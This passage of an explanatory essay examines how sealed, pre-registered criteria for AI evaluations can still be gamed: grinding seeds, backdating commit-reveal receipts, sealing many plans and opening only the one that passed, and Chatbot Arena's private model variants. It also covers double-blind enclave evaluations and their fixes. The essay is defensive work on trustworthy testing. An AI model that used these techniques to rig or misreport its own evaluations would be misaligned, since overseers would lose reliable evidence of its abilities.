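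Using the value as the seed is much better. Two random draws of 200 questions from a pool of 10,000 share only 4 questions on average, so Monday's replies would be almost useless. To get around this, the evaluator would have to put all 10,000 questions to the model on Monday and wait to see which ones are drawn. That takes 50 times as much computation but may still be cheap. At the GPU price in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave experiment, running the whole pool on a small model would cost about $6.

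An evaluator who did this would also know which pass mark the model was likely to meet. If the model got 84% of the pool right on Monday, it would meet a pass mark of 80% on about 95% of random draws. The later seed would prove that the questions were selected after the seal, but not that the model answered them after it.

The evaluator can rule out stored replies by generating the questions from the beacon value. For example, each question can be an arithmetic or programming task with blanks for the numbers. The software hashes the beacon value together with the question's position and fills in the blanks from the digest. With enough possible numbers, nobody can prepare replies to every version. A verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the log contains the resulting questions. This method suits tasks that software can generate and grade, but not questions that an expert has to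 write by hand.

Panossian's study used a later beacon value to decide which prompts got which format. An experimenter could have collected replies to both formats beforehand, then kept the half that matched the value. The study's additional check that OpenAI created each reply after the stamp was therefore important, although a verifier has to trust the study's records of those times.

Secure hardware offers another way to include a value chosen after the seal. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each user sends the enclave a nonce and checks that the enclave's signed statement includes it. If a verifier picks the nonce after the seal is public, the enclave must have signed the statement after the seal. The test could still have run earlier, because an enclave that finished a test on Monday could sign a new statement on Tuesday. To show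 that the test also ran after the seal, the enclave's software would have to require the nonce before starting the test and sign it together with the results.

All of these methods cover only the official run. Before sealing the criteria, an evaluator could test the model on similar questions made from other values, learn that it usually scores about 0.87, and set the passing score at 0.85. Preventing this requires withholding something the evaluator would need for those practice runs until the seal is public.

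### Withholding the questions or the model

Running a test requires both the questions and the model. If a second party withholds either one from the evaluator until the seal is public, the evaluator can't have seen a result when it chose the pass mark.

When a developer tests its own model, an outside organisation has to hold the questions. The developer seals its pass mark and scoring rule along with the model, and the organisation checks that the seal is public before it releases the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* recommends the same order, but without sealing the pass mark and scoring rule.

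When an outside laboratory does the testing, the developer can instead withhold the model, giving the laboratory access only after it has published its seal. This protects better against practice runs, because a laboratory without access to the model can't test it at all, while a developer waiting for secret questions can still try its model on similar ones.

A model's public release date can also show, without any special arrangement, that the test ran after its criteria were fixed. A laboratory that sealed its criteria before the release couldn't have used the released version to choose its pass mark, unless it had early access. Developers often give some outside testers early access, so the verifier needs to know whether this laboratory was among them.

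Controlled access relies on trust in whoever holds the questions or the model, rather than on a mathematical proof. The holder could leak either one early, and the seal would look the same. This risk is lower if the holder gains nothing from a pass, or if the holder and the evaluator have opposing interests. The verifier should also ask for the holder's own dated record of the release, because the evaluator's account of when it got access is also unsupported.

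### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations. Even during the test, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

The partners tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with two sets of prompts. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

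Both tests ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with software from the non-profit OpenMined. As in Schnabl and colleagues' design, each party checks the enclave's attestation before uploading its secrets. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each party also reviews the other's code. Either party may black out secret passages of its code if software confirms that those passages use only approved functions, which can't send data out. The enclave runs the code once both parties have approved it, and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off, but has no other privilege.

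According to the people who kept them, the AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. If so, nobody could have based a pass mark on earlier scores for those prompts, which makes the reserve set useful for pre-registration as well as secrecy. The enclave can't confirm that the prompts were unused.

The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Google's engineers didn't have time to rebuild the model using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google, which owned the model and the cloud, also used its own services to sign and verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires users to trust Google more.

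The pilot shows that two organisations will put real secrets into such a system. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024 with only public material. That trial tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

Computational overhead seems to be less of an obstacle than it was for Schnabl and colleagues, whose enclave had no graphics processor. The 2026 pilot used an NVIDIA H100 processor with a built-in enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%. They take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and give no measurement of their own. They think the main burdens now are legal agreements and code review.

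Trask and colleagues report no scores and mention no sealed pass mark, so the pilot is evidence about secrecy but not about pre-registration. The evaluator could easily add a pass mark in an unredacted line of the test code, so the developer would have to read and approve it before the enclave ran anything. An outsider who trusted neither side would still want a timestamp on that code and proof that the run came later.

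### Plans that allow changes

Criteria fixed before a test constrain the evaluator only if it has to follow them. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluator submits its plan to a repository that records the time. The evaluator may adjust the plan after pilot tests and again after a first look at the data, but the final report must explain every departure.

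*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that this kind of flexibility defeats one of the main purposes of pre-registration. A fixed procedure has a known rate of false positives, which here means models that pass by luck. If researchers can adjust the plan, that rate is unknown, because nobody can say what they would have changed if the data had come out differently. On this view, the rate is unknown even when they changed nothing. The paper also cites evidence from several fields that researchers often depart from their plans.

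In the running example, suppose the sealed plan lets the evaluator exclude questions that turn out to be faulty. The model gets 168 of 200 right, a score of 0.84, and fails. The evaluator then finds faults in three of the questions the model got wrong. Excluding them raises the score to 168 out of 197, or 0.853, and the model passes without any change to the sealed file. If a model would get 84% of the whole pool right, an evaluator who can always find three such questions raises its chance of passing from about 39% to about 55%.

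Evaluators find real faults in questions, so banning changes would sometimes preserve a wrong score. A better rule is to seal the procedure for excluding questions too. For example, somebody who hasn't seen the model's replies could decide which questions are faulty, and the evaluator could report the score with and without those questions. Carro and colleagues' requirement to explain departures helps because readers can check the explanation, but it doesn't make the test's error rate known again.

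### Who asks for pre-registration, and who does it

Guidance on AI evaluation has begun to recommend documenting criteria in advance. On 30 January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, and took comments until 31 March. According to Öztürk's Manifund appeal, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The appeal also cites a paper by 48 authors on auditing the most advanced AI developers, which recommends that evaluators preregister their protocols before they know the results.

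In the framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to register or commit to their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria before the run. They mention publishing a hash for plans that have to stay private.

Data from Reuel and colleagues suggest that hardly anyone pre-registers evaluation criteria where readers can see them. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a pre-registration, and they found it filled in for 0 of 635 benchmarks. This is better evidence that public records don't link to pre-registrations than that none exist, because the project gathers most of its data from existing sources and deliberately leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. The count also concerns benchmarks, while a pass mark belongs to a particular test of a particular model.

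Öztürk found that a reader could work out the rule for a good result in 3 of the 29 Singapore case studies. The count shows whether evaluators published their rules, but not when they set them. An evaluator may have fixed its pass mark early and never published it, or published one that it chose late. According to the Manifund appeal, only one of the 29 states an explicit number, the 80% mark that auditors of hiring software customarily use to check whether one group's selection rate is far below another's.

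There is little sign of demand for PRML itself. In May 2026 the project used its own method to predict that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and none did. In late August the Manifund appeal reported two conversations about paid pilots but no completed sale. Öztürk has set a deadline of 1 February 2027. The project will go into maintenance mode unless, by then, someone who relies on evaluations requires a PRML receipt before accepting one, a paid engagement closes, or another evaluation framework builds in PRML as an option.

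This test has changed. The appeal originally gave 1 December 2026 as the date and accepted only adoption by another framework. On 29 August, Öztürk added a correction with the later date and the wider criteria, explaining that an internal record already contained both changes. Readers know about the original version because Öztürk disclosed it, so they are relying on the kind of trust that PRML is meant to make unnecessary.

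Öztürk says the format's main technical gap is the missing link between a sealed file and the run that followed, and has asked for $13,000 to work on it. The falsify changelog now lists a `linkage` command with steps called start, finish and verify. The documentation still includes the receipt's warning about the order of events.

### The case for an ordinary assessment plan

The Manifund appeal describes an assurance firm's objection as the best Öztürk has received so far. The firm saw no need for another layer of proof because it already works from a managed assessment plan, which fixes the criteria before testing starts. Öztürk concedes in the appeal that, although the technical gap may be real, the need for a tool to fill it is narrower than Öztürk had thought, and presents the February deadline as a way to find out.

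The objection is strong when only the firm and its client need convincing. If each keeps a signed copy of the plan, neither can alter the other's copy, and the client can object if the pass mark changes. The objection is weaker when a regulator or the public relies on the result. The firm wants to keep its client and the client wants to pass, so they could agree on a new plan after the test, sign it and backdate it. Having the original plan timestamped would prevent this for almost no money or effort, and the firm could do it without adopting PRML. Neither a managed plan nor a PRML receipt would reveal a private run made before the plan existed.

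## Why a value sealed in advance may still have been picked

A seal shows that a value was fixed by a certain time, but not how the evaluator arrived at it. An evaluator who tries fifty seeds in private and seals the best one gets the same kind of timestamp, log entry and successful opening as one who seals the first seed they generate.

### The arithmetic of grinding

Suppose the model in the running example would get 83% of the whole pool right, so it isn't really good enough for a pass mark of 0.85. With 200 independently drawn questions, the chance of 170 or more right answers is

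q = Σ C(200, k) × 0.83^k × 0.17^(200−k), summed over k from 170 to 200

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 200. This comes to 0.259, so one honestly drawn seed passes the model about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who tries s seeds finds at least one that passes with probability

1 − (1 − q)^s

With ten seeds, the probability that at least one reaches 0.85 is 1 − 0.741^10, or 95%. The evaluator needs about four seeds on average to reach 0.85, and about 13 to reach the 0.87 in the example.

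| Share of the pool the model gets right | 1 seed | 10 seeds | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |

The evaluator can try many seeds after putting all 10,000 questions to the model just once and storing the marks. Each seed then only requires adding up 200 stored marks, so an ordinary computer can try a million seeds in minutes. The best of a million would give a score of about 0.94 for a model that gets 83% of the pool right.

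### How far seeds move real scores

An evaluation can use one seed to draw the questions and another to control the randomness in the model's replies. An evaluator can grind either seed, trying many values and keeping one that gives a preferred result.

The reply seed has little effect if the evaluator sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three such runs of one model with different seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. In the running example, that choice alone gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

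At higher temperatures the reply seed can matter a great deal. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 runs of each of nine models on mathematics tests. The top of that range looks too high, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test can't exceed about 9 points if a model's replies to different questions vary independently. But each question on such a test is worth 3.3 points, so even a small change in the number of correct answers can reorder a ranking. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which compares 16 seeds, some small models with the right seed matched or beat larger ones.

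*LongReasonArena* (2025) reports scores from 47.8 to 50.6 for one model across eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.86, and calls the results stable. That is fair for a rough comparison of models, but with a pass mark of 50, the model would have passed on only one of the eight seeds, seed 5.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, is closer to the running example because each of its 20 seeds drew new test data. Across eight models, more than 94% of the variance in accuracy was common to all the draws. But that percentage depends on how much the models and conditions differ. If some score 40% and others 95%, it will be high even when each score changes by a few points from draw to draw.

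Grinding therefore works best on short tests and when the model's accuracy is near the pass mark. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the 83% model's chance of passing per seed falls from 26% to under 1%. If the evaluator can use the whole pool, there is no question seed to pick.

### Which values chance can choose

Nobody has a good reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43. The same goes for the subset of questions, their order, and the assignment of prompts to formats. Using an unpredictable draw to set these values can prevent the evaluator from picking them.

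The pass mark and the metric cannot be drawn at random because they need judgement. A random draw might set the pass mark at 0.31, which nobody could use. The number of questions, the wording of the prompts and the rule for excluding faulty questions also need judgement, so an evaluator can always fit any of these choices to results it has already seen.

For these values, the evaluator should disclose its pilot runs, the trial runs it made while designing the test. A useful disclosure gives the model version, the questions, the score of each run, and what the evaluator changed afterwards. If a pilot scored 0.86 and the evaluator then set the mark at 0.85, readers can see that the mark may have been chosen to fit that score. Pilot runs are often necessary to find faults in the software, so disclosing them needn't be embarrassing, though readers can't confirm that the list is complete. The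 evaluator can also justify the mark by something outside the test, such as the accuracy of the staff the model would replace, or have it set by someone who hasn't seen any scores.

### Well-known constants

An evaluator might use a familiar number as the seed, such as 42 in machine learning, to show that it didn't pick the seed for its result. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) mentions a "common belief" that 42 works better than other seeds, and finds no support for this in a comparison of five seeds for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). But 42 can still be lucky for one model and one pool. An evaluator could also try 0, 1, 7, 100, 123, 1234, 1337, 2026 and the date of the test. With 42, that makes ten seeds and a 95% chance that at least one is lucky.

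Cryptographers had the same argument about elliptic curves. Many encryption systems rely on an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are large numbers fixed by a standard. A saboteur who secretly knew how to break certain curves would want one of them in the standard. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues write as mock advisers to this saboteur. They had no secret weakness to exploit, so they used the text "BADA55" in a curve's numbers as a stand-in for one.

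Some standards call their elliptic curves "verifiably random" because they publish a seed, and anyone can check that hashing the seed gives the curve. Bernstein and colleagues, writing as the BADA55 Research Team, point out that this check would still pass if nobody had used any randomness. They tried one seed after another until the curve's coefficient b began with BADA55EC, which happens about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the curve also passed the usual public security tests. They made three such curves, one of which took less than seven hours on 41 graphics cards. The published seeds still hashed to the curves, and an evaluator's sealed value of 42 would likewise match its hash even if the evaluator had picked it after trying others.

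A German-led consortium called Brainpool had already objected to unexplained seeds. It took its own from the digits of π and e, which cryptographers call "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because a magician shows an empty sleeve. Bernstein and colleagues manipulated these too, by varying the procedure around the constant:

| Choice | Options they used |
|---|---|
| constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 33 |
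| where to start reading its digits, and how to round | about 3 |
| hash function | 10 |
| size and position of a counter | 9 |
| length of the input and order of its bytes | 12 |
| how a and b share the seed | 8 |

Each option sounds reasonable by itself, and combining them gives roughly a million procedures. Each procedure has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of producing a curve coefficient *a* that contains the text BADA55, so the researchers expected several hits and found them. They presented a curve based on cos(1) with a plausible reason for every choice. According to the BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015), Johannes Merkle, a co-author of a Brainpool document, objected that cos(1) was arbitrary and that π and e were far more prominent. The team then produced a curve from e that also contained BADA55.

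Bernstein and colleagues found that people who see one such procedure can hardly imagine how many others were available. They don't claim that anyone rigged a real standard, but they discovered that most of Brainpool's published curves didn't come from its published procedure. They had not seen anyone mention this mismatch before, and a published procedure gives little protection if nobody checks the results against it.

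Constants are even weaker protection for an AI evaluation. The saboteur needed a result that occurs once in 131,000 tries, but the evaluator with the 83% model needs one that occurs once in four. On average, the evaluator would have to try only four natural-sounding rules, such as using the digits of π, the hash of the model's name, the date, or 42. A constant that everyone agreed on years ago would remove this choice, but the developer could then train the model on the questions that constant selects.

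### Flipping a coin with the verifier

The evaluator and the verifier can instead produce the seed together:

1. The evaluator picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 617, and sends the verifier a salted commitment to it.
2. The verifier replies with its own random number, say 425.
3. The evaluator opens the commitment.
4. Both add the numbers and keep the last three digits. The sum is 1,042, so the seed is 42.

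The verifier can't see 617 before replying, and the evaluator can't change it afterwards. If either picks at random, the seed is random whatever the other does.

The idea comes from *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), in which a newly divorced couple in different cities have to decide who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice commits to a number and Bob guesses whether it is odd or even. Blum recommended the method whenever one party has to use a random number but would benefit from choosing it.

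The evaluator learns the seed after step 2, before the verifier does. If its stored marks show that seed 42 fails, it can claim that its computer crashed and never open the commitment. If the evaluator and verifier then start again, the evaluator gets a second draw, and the 83% model's chance of passing rises from 26% to 45%. Using the verifier's 425 alone as the seed doesn't help, because the evaluator still gets to choose between two seeds. Blum foresaw that a party might dislike the result and stop, and proposed signed messages and a judge who makes both sides finish.

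A longer exchange of messages can reduce this advantage but not remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party coin flip, one side can influence the result by quitting early. At every stage, each side has a fallback result in case the other quits. The two fallbacks are unrelated at the start and must agree at the end, so at some stage one of them shifts, and a cheat can gain by quitting there. According to Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Cleve's bound for r rounds of messages is a bias of at least

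1 / (8r + 2)

Ten rounds therefore leave a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points. Moran and colleagues designed a protocol whose bias is at most about twice this minimum.

Cleve's theorem assumes that the honest side must get a result even if the other side quits. An evaluation doesn't need that. The verifier can announce beforehand that an unopened commitment counts as a failed test, so the evaluator gains nothing by quitting. The rule also penalizes an honest evaluator that loses its salt, but keeping a backup is easy.

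A coin flip convinces only the verifier who took part in it. Anyone else who sees the numbers 617 and 425 can't tell whether the two sides agreed on them beforehand.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon also lets outsiders check the draw. drand, which Bittensor uses to unlock its validators' scores, runs on servers called nodes. According to drand's *Specification*, the nodes first generate a key together, with each node creating a random secret and giving every other node a share of it. If a node receives a bad share, it sends a complaint, and the sender of the share must reveal the correct one or be excluded from the process.

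In each round, the nodes use their shares to sign the round's number. Once enough of them have signed, anyone can combine their contributions into a single signature, and its hash is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the nodes can't choose the value. They also can't calculate it early unless enough of them collude. In that case, they could calculate every future value, and outsiders might never notice.

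drand's main public chain for this purpose issues a value every three seconds, on a timetable that started on 23 August 2023. An evaluator can therefore name a round by its number long in advance. The round for 10:00:00 UTC on 2 February 2026, for example, is number 25,741,012. The timetable also exposes mistakes. An example receipt in NoCherry's draft specification combines a date of 6 February 2026 with round 35,200,000, which isn't due until 27 December 2026. The number is presumably a placeholder.

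NIST runs another beacon, which issues a signed 512-bit value every 60 seconds, according to NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*. The verifier has to trust this one agency not to choose a value or leak it early.

Hashing values from several sources together can reduce the trust needed in each, but the order of publication matters. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposed deriving a new elliptic curve from the draws of many national lotteries in February 2016. Bernstein (2016) replied on a public mailing list that insiders have rigged lotteries before. An attacker would need to control only the last draws, since all the other numbers would be known by then. An evaluator who combines NIST's value with drand's should therefore use a drand round that comes after the NIST value. NIST then can't see the drand value when it publishes, and the drand nodes can't change that value.

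Blockchains can be weaker sources of randomness than they look. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (2025) describes how participants in many blockchains can resample the chain's random value several times and keep the outcome they like best. Bitcoin miners can similarly throw away a block that gives an unwelcome value, but this costs them more because they lose the block's reward.

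### Sealing everything else first

A beacon value can't be picked, but an evaluator who hasn't yet said how it will use the value can still pick the use. It could wait for the value and then try a dozen ways of turning it into 200 questions. Maxwell (2016), in *Million Dollar Curve*, a message in the same mailing-list discussion, proposed fixing the use of the randomness first, in a document with a known hash. For the running example, the full procedure is this:

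1. The evaluator writes down everything except the seed: the model version, the pool in a fixed order, the number of questions, the prompts and settings, the metric, the pass mark, and the rule for excluding questions.
2. It names the beacon and the round, here drand's round for 10:00:00 on 2 February.
3. It adds an exact derivation rule. For example: hash the beacon value together with each question's position from 1 to 10,000, and use the 200 questions with the smallest digests.
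4. It says what happens if something goes wrong. If drand is down, the evaluator uses the next round that drand issues. If the test crashes, it repeats the test with the same questions and keeps both logs.
5. It seals all of this, gets a timestamp from an outside authority at 09:00, and enters the commitment in a public log under a key it announced beforehand.
6. After 10:00, it fetches the beacon value, derives the questions and runs the test.
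7. It publishes the record, the salt, the timestamp token, the log proof and the results.

The verifier checks that the timestamp is earlier than the round, checks drand's signature on the value, and derives the 200 questions again.

The derivation rule must specify the exact arithmetic. Seeding a programming language's built-in random generator with the beacon value isn't enough because, as NoCherry explains, Python and JavaScript use different generators and produce different results from the same seed. NoCherry's rule selects a given share of a list and rounds up. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.07 × 100 comes out slightly above 7, so software would select eight items out of 100, while someone using exact decimals would select seven.

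With this procedure, the 83% model's chance of passing goes back to 26%. It doesn't fall further because an honest draw can still be lucky. The procedure doesn't stop an evaluator from fitting the pass mark to an earlier private run. The evaluator could also seal several records that name different rounds and show only the one that went well, so a verifier has to count the log entries.

### What NoCherry's draft gets right and wrong

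NoCherry's draft uses a similar order. The user sends a server a signed list of digests, and the server records when the list arrives. The server then waits for the next drand value, which determines the items the user is supposed to publish. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* suggests this for AI benchmarks, so that a developer "can't cherry-pick results". An evaluator could also use it to draw questions, by submitting the digests of all 10,000 and asking for 2% of them.

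The problem is that the user doesn't name the round. The server uses whichever round comes next, so every new submission gets a new draw. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol* presents this as an advantage for anyone who wants repeated random audits of a single file. If each submission has a 10% chance of selection, the beacon has about a 65% chance of selecting the file at least once in ten submissions, and a chance above 90% in 22.

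By the same arithmetic, a cheating evaluator with the 83% model needs about four submissions on average to get a draw that passes, which takes about 12 seconds. Even with the 75% model, the evaluator would need only about 2,400 submissions, which would take two hours.

The evaluator also doesn't have to wait between attempts. For lists of more than 20 items, the draft's selection rule uses the beacon value to pick positions in the list as the user ordered it. The evaluator can therefore submit the same questions in a hundred different orders within the same three seconds and get a hundred different draws.

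An evaluator can get several draws from one unchanged commitment. Under the draft, users should send each commitment to all known servers, and each server uses the first beacon value after the commitment reaches it. If the evaluator sends the commitment to one server now and to another three seconds later, the two receipts will contain different selections. The draft treats a commitment as valid if any one server has recorded it, and doesn't require the servers to agree.

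Each receipt shows how many commitments the same key made in the past hour and month. The server signs these counts but never refuses a submission because of them. They would reveal forty attempts made with one key on one server. But a user can generate a new key with a single command, and forty attempts with forty keys produce receipts that each show one commitment. Using several servers also keeps the counts low, since each server counts only the commitments it receives. The counts are useful if the evaluator announces its key before the test and the verifier rejects receipts from any other key. The verifier should also either name the server in advance or ask all the servers for their counts soon after the test, since they delete their data after a month by default.

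The draft also claims too much for its timestamps. Each receipt includes the beacon value that was current when the commitment arrived, and the draft says that this limits backdating by a server to about three seconds. It doesn't, because drand's old values stay public. Suppose the evaluator and a dishonest server make a receipt in April and date it 2 February, 09:59:58:

1. The evaluator types a February date into the commitment and signs it.
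2. The server copies the drand value from 09:59:57 into the receipt as the current one.
3. It uses the value from 10:00:00 to make the selection.
4. It signs the receipt.

The signatures are valid, both beacon values are genuine, the second comes after the claimed time of arrival, and the selection is correct. A beacon value is not-before evidence, so it shows that the receipt was made no earlier than 09:59:57 on 2 February. This stops a server from giving a receipt a future date but doesn't stop it from backdating one.

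A dishonest server also makes grinding much easier. By February 2026, drand's chain had issued more than 25 million values. The evaluator could search them all for one that selects easy questions, then have the server backdate the receipt to just before that value was issued. Nothing in this receipt would reveal the backdating, although the draft says that backdating is detectable and relies on the reputation of the institutions that run the servers.

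Three changes would fix most of this. The user could name a future round in the signed part of the commitment, so that resending the commitment to any server would give the same selection. An RFC 3161 timestamp token from an unrelated authority, dated before that round, would rule out backdating unless the authority also cheated. A public log would show how many lists the evaluator had submitted under its announced key, including lists that only reordered the same questions.

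## Results that are sealed and never shown

An evaluator who can't alter a sealed record can still mislead people by choosing which records to open. Suppose three AI models are about to take a test, and a forecaster wants to appear to have predicted the results. Each model can pass or fail, so there are eight possible outcomes. The forecaster writes down all eight, seals each one with its own salt, and gets a timestamp for each commitment. After the test, the forecaster opens the one that turned out right and never mentions the other seven.

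The forecaster couldn't have failed, but readers see a valid opening with a genuine date and conclude that the forecaster predicted three results in a row, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. This many-envelopes trick works even with a perfect hash function, because each prediction has its own digest. The 2007 election stunt needed a broken hash function, because all twelve files had to share one digest.

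### The arithmetic of unopened envelopes

If n sealed claims rule each other out and each has probability p of coming true, the chance that one of them does is n × p. For the eight predictions, that is 8 × 1/8 = 1. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is also the formula for grinding.

| Chance that each claim comes true | 1 sealed | 8 sealed | 20 sealed |
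|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 64% |
| 26% | 26% | 91% | 99.8% |

The last row applies to the model that would answer 83% of the pool correctly and passes on 26% of random draws. Its evaluator could seal eight complete plans, each using a different future beacon round, run all eight, and open only one that passed. That plan would have been sealed before its beacon value existed, and the value would determine the questions exactly as planned.

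A good model, by comparison, passes 95% of the time. If the evaluator sealed only one plan, a pass is 3.7 times as likely from the good model as from the 83% model, which is useful evidence. If the evaluator sealed eight plans and revealed only one that passed, that result is only 1.1 times as likely from the good model, so the reader learns almost nothing.

A reader who knows how many plans the evaluator sealed can count every unopened one as a failure. The evaluator may have an innocent reason for not opening a plan, such as a cancelled test or, as with Anthropic's unopened hashes, content that is still dangerous. But the evaluator can give that reason, and without it a reader can't tell these cases from a hidden failure.

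A single Merkle root can cover a million predictions, so the number of published digests doesn't show how many predictions were sealed. A million is about enough to cover every possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no results, and someone could then reveal only the correct one. A record format can keep one digest from covering many predictions by requiring each logged digest to be the salted hash of a single record.

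### The private models on Chatbot Arena

A well-documented case of selective disclosure in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), where no results were sealed. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. Developers don't control the votes, but they can test unreleased models under made-up names and see the scores before deciding what to release.

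In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's 27 all appeared in March, just before it released Llama 4, and a separate leaderboard for images had 16 more. The paper's conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

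A score is partly strength and partly luck, so whoever publishes the highest of several scores also selects for luck. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N variants, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where E is the average over many repetitions and β̂_k is the score of any one variant. Singh and colleagues assume that the variants come from the same distribution and that their scores vary.

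The researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they tested the effect with models from Cohere, the AI company where most of them work. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap. At that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

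The paper's simulation is less convincing. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores, because more variants should give a larger gain.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It also said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Each side is partly right about whether the practice was secret, because LMArena had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024 but did not promise until this reply to state explicitly that developers may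 test several variants.

Fresh votes do remove the luck, as the operator says, but private testing still lets a provider find the variant that best suits Arena's voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, the version without this customisation did significantly worse, which readers could not have learned from extra votes for the customised model.

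Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena (2026) says its revenue comes from evaluation services it sells to AI labs.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the operator permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. The operator first promised a milder change. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of 30 April 2026) marks the score of any model that had anonymous tests before its release as preliminary, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. Under the newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately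 and withdraw a model. Once the test of a public model starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score, but readers still don't learn how many private variants came before that model.

### Trial registration in medicine

Medical researchers can mislead in the same way by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the ones that came out well. Trial registers exist to prevent this. Before a trial starts, the researchers register a public, dated list of the outcomes they will measure, and several countries require this by law.

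Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers then report what they registered. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015, and compared each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. They accepted any change that the researchers had openly declared. Even so, 58 of the 67 reports had discrepancies:

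| | Number | Share reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Planned primary (main) outcomes | 97 | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes | 818 | 55% |
| New outcomes that the report didn't declare as new | 365 | – |

A discrepancy doesn't prove that the researchers picked a flattering result. In an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

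Nobody could have counted the missing outcomes without the dated entries. But the entries had little effect until somebody compared them with the reports, which took one to seven hours per trial. The team wrote to the five journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of them rejected every letter. For AI evaluations, software could do most of the comparison if the plans and results had a standard format, but a regulator or customer would still have to act on the findings.

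A drug trial is also harder to run in secret than an AI evaluation, because it needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee. Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* warns of "infinite re-experimenting", in which researchers keep repeating a registered experiment and report only a success. Repeating a trial with patients is slow and expensive, but an evaluator can repeat a 200-question test in minutes.

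### Remedies for unopened commitments

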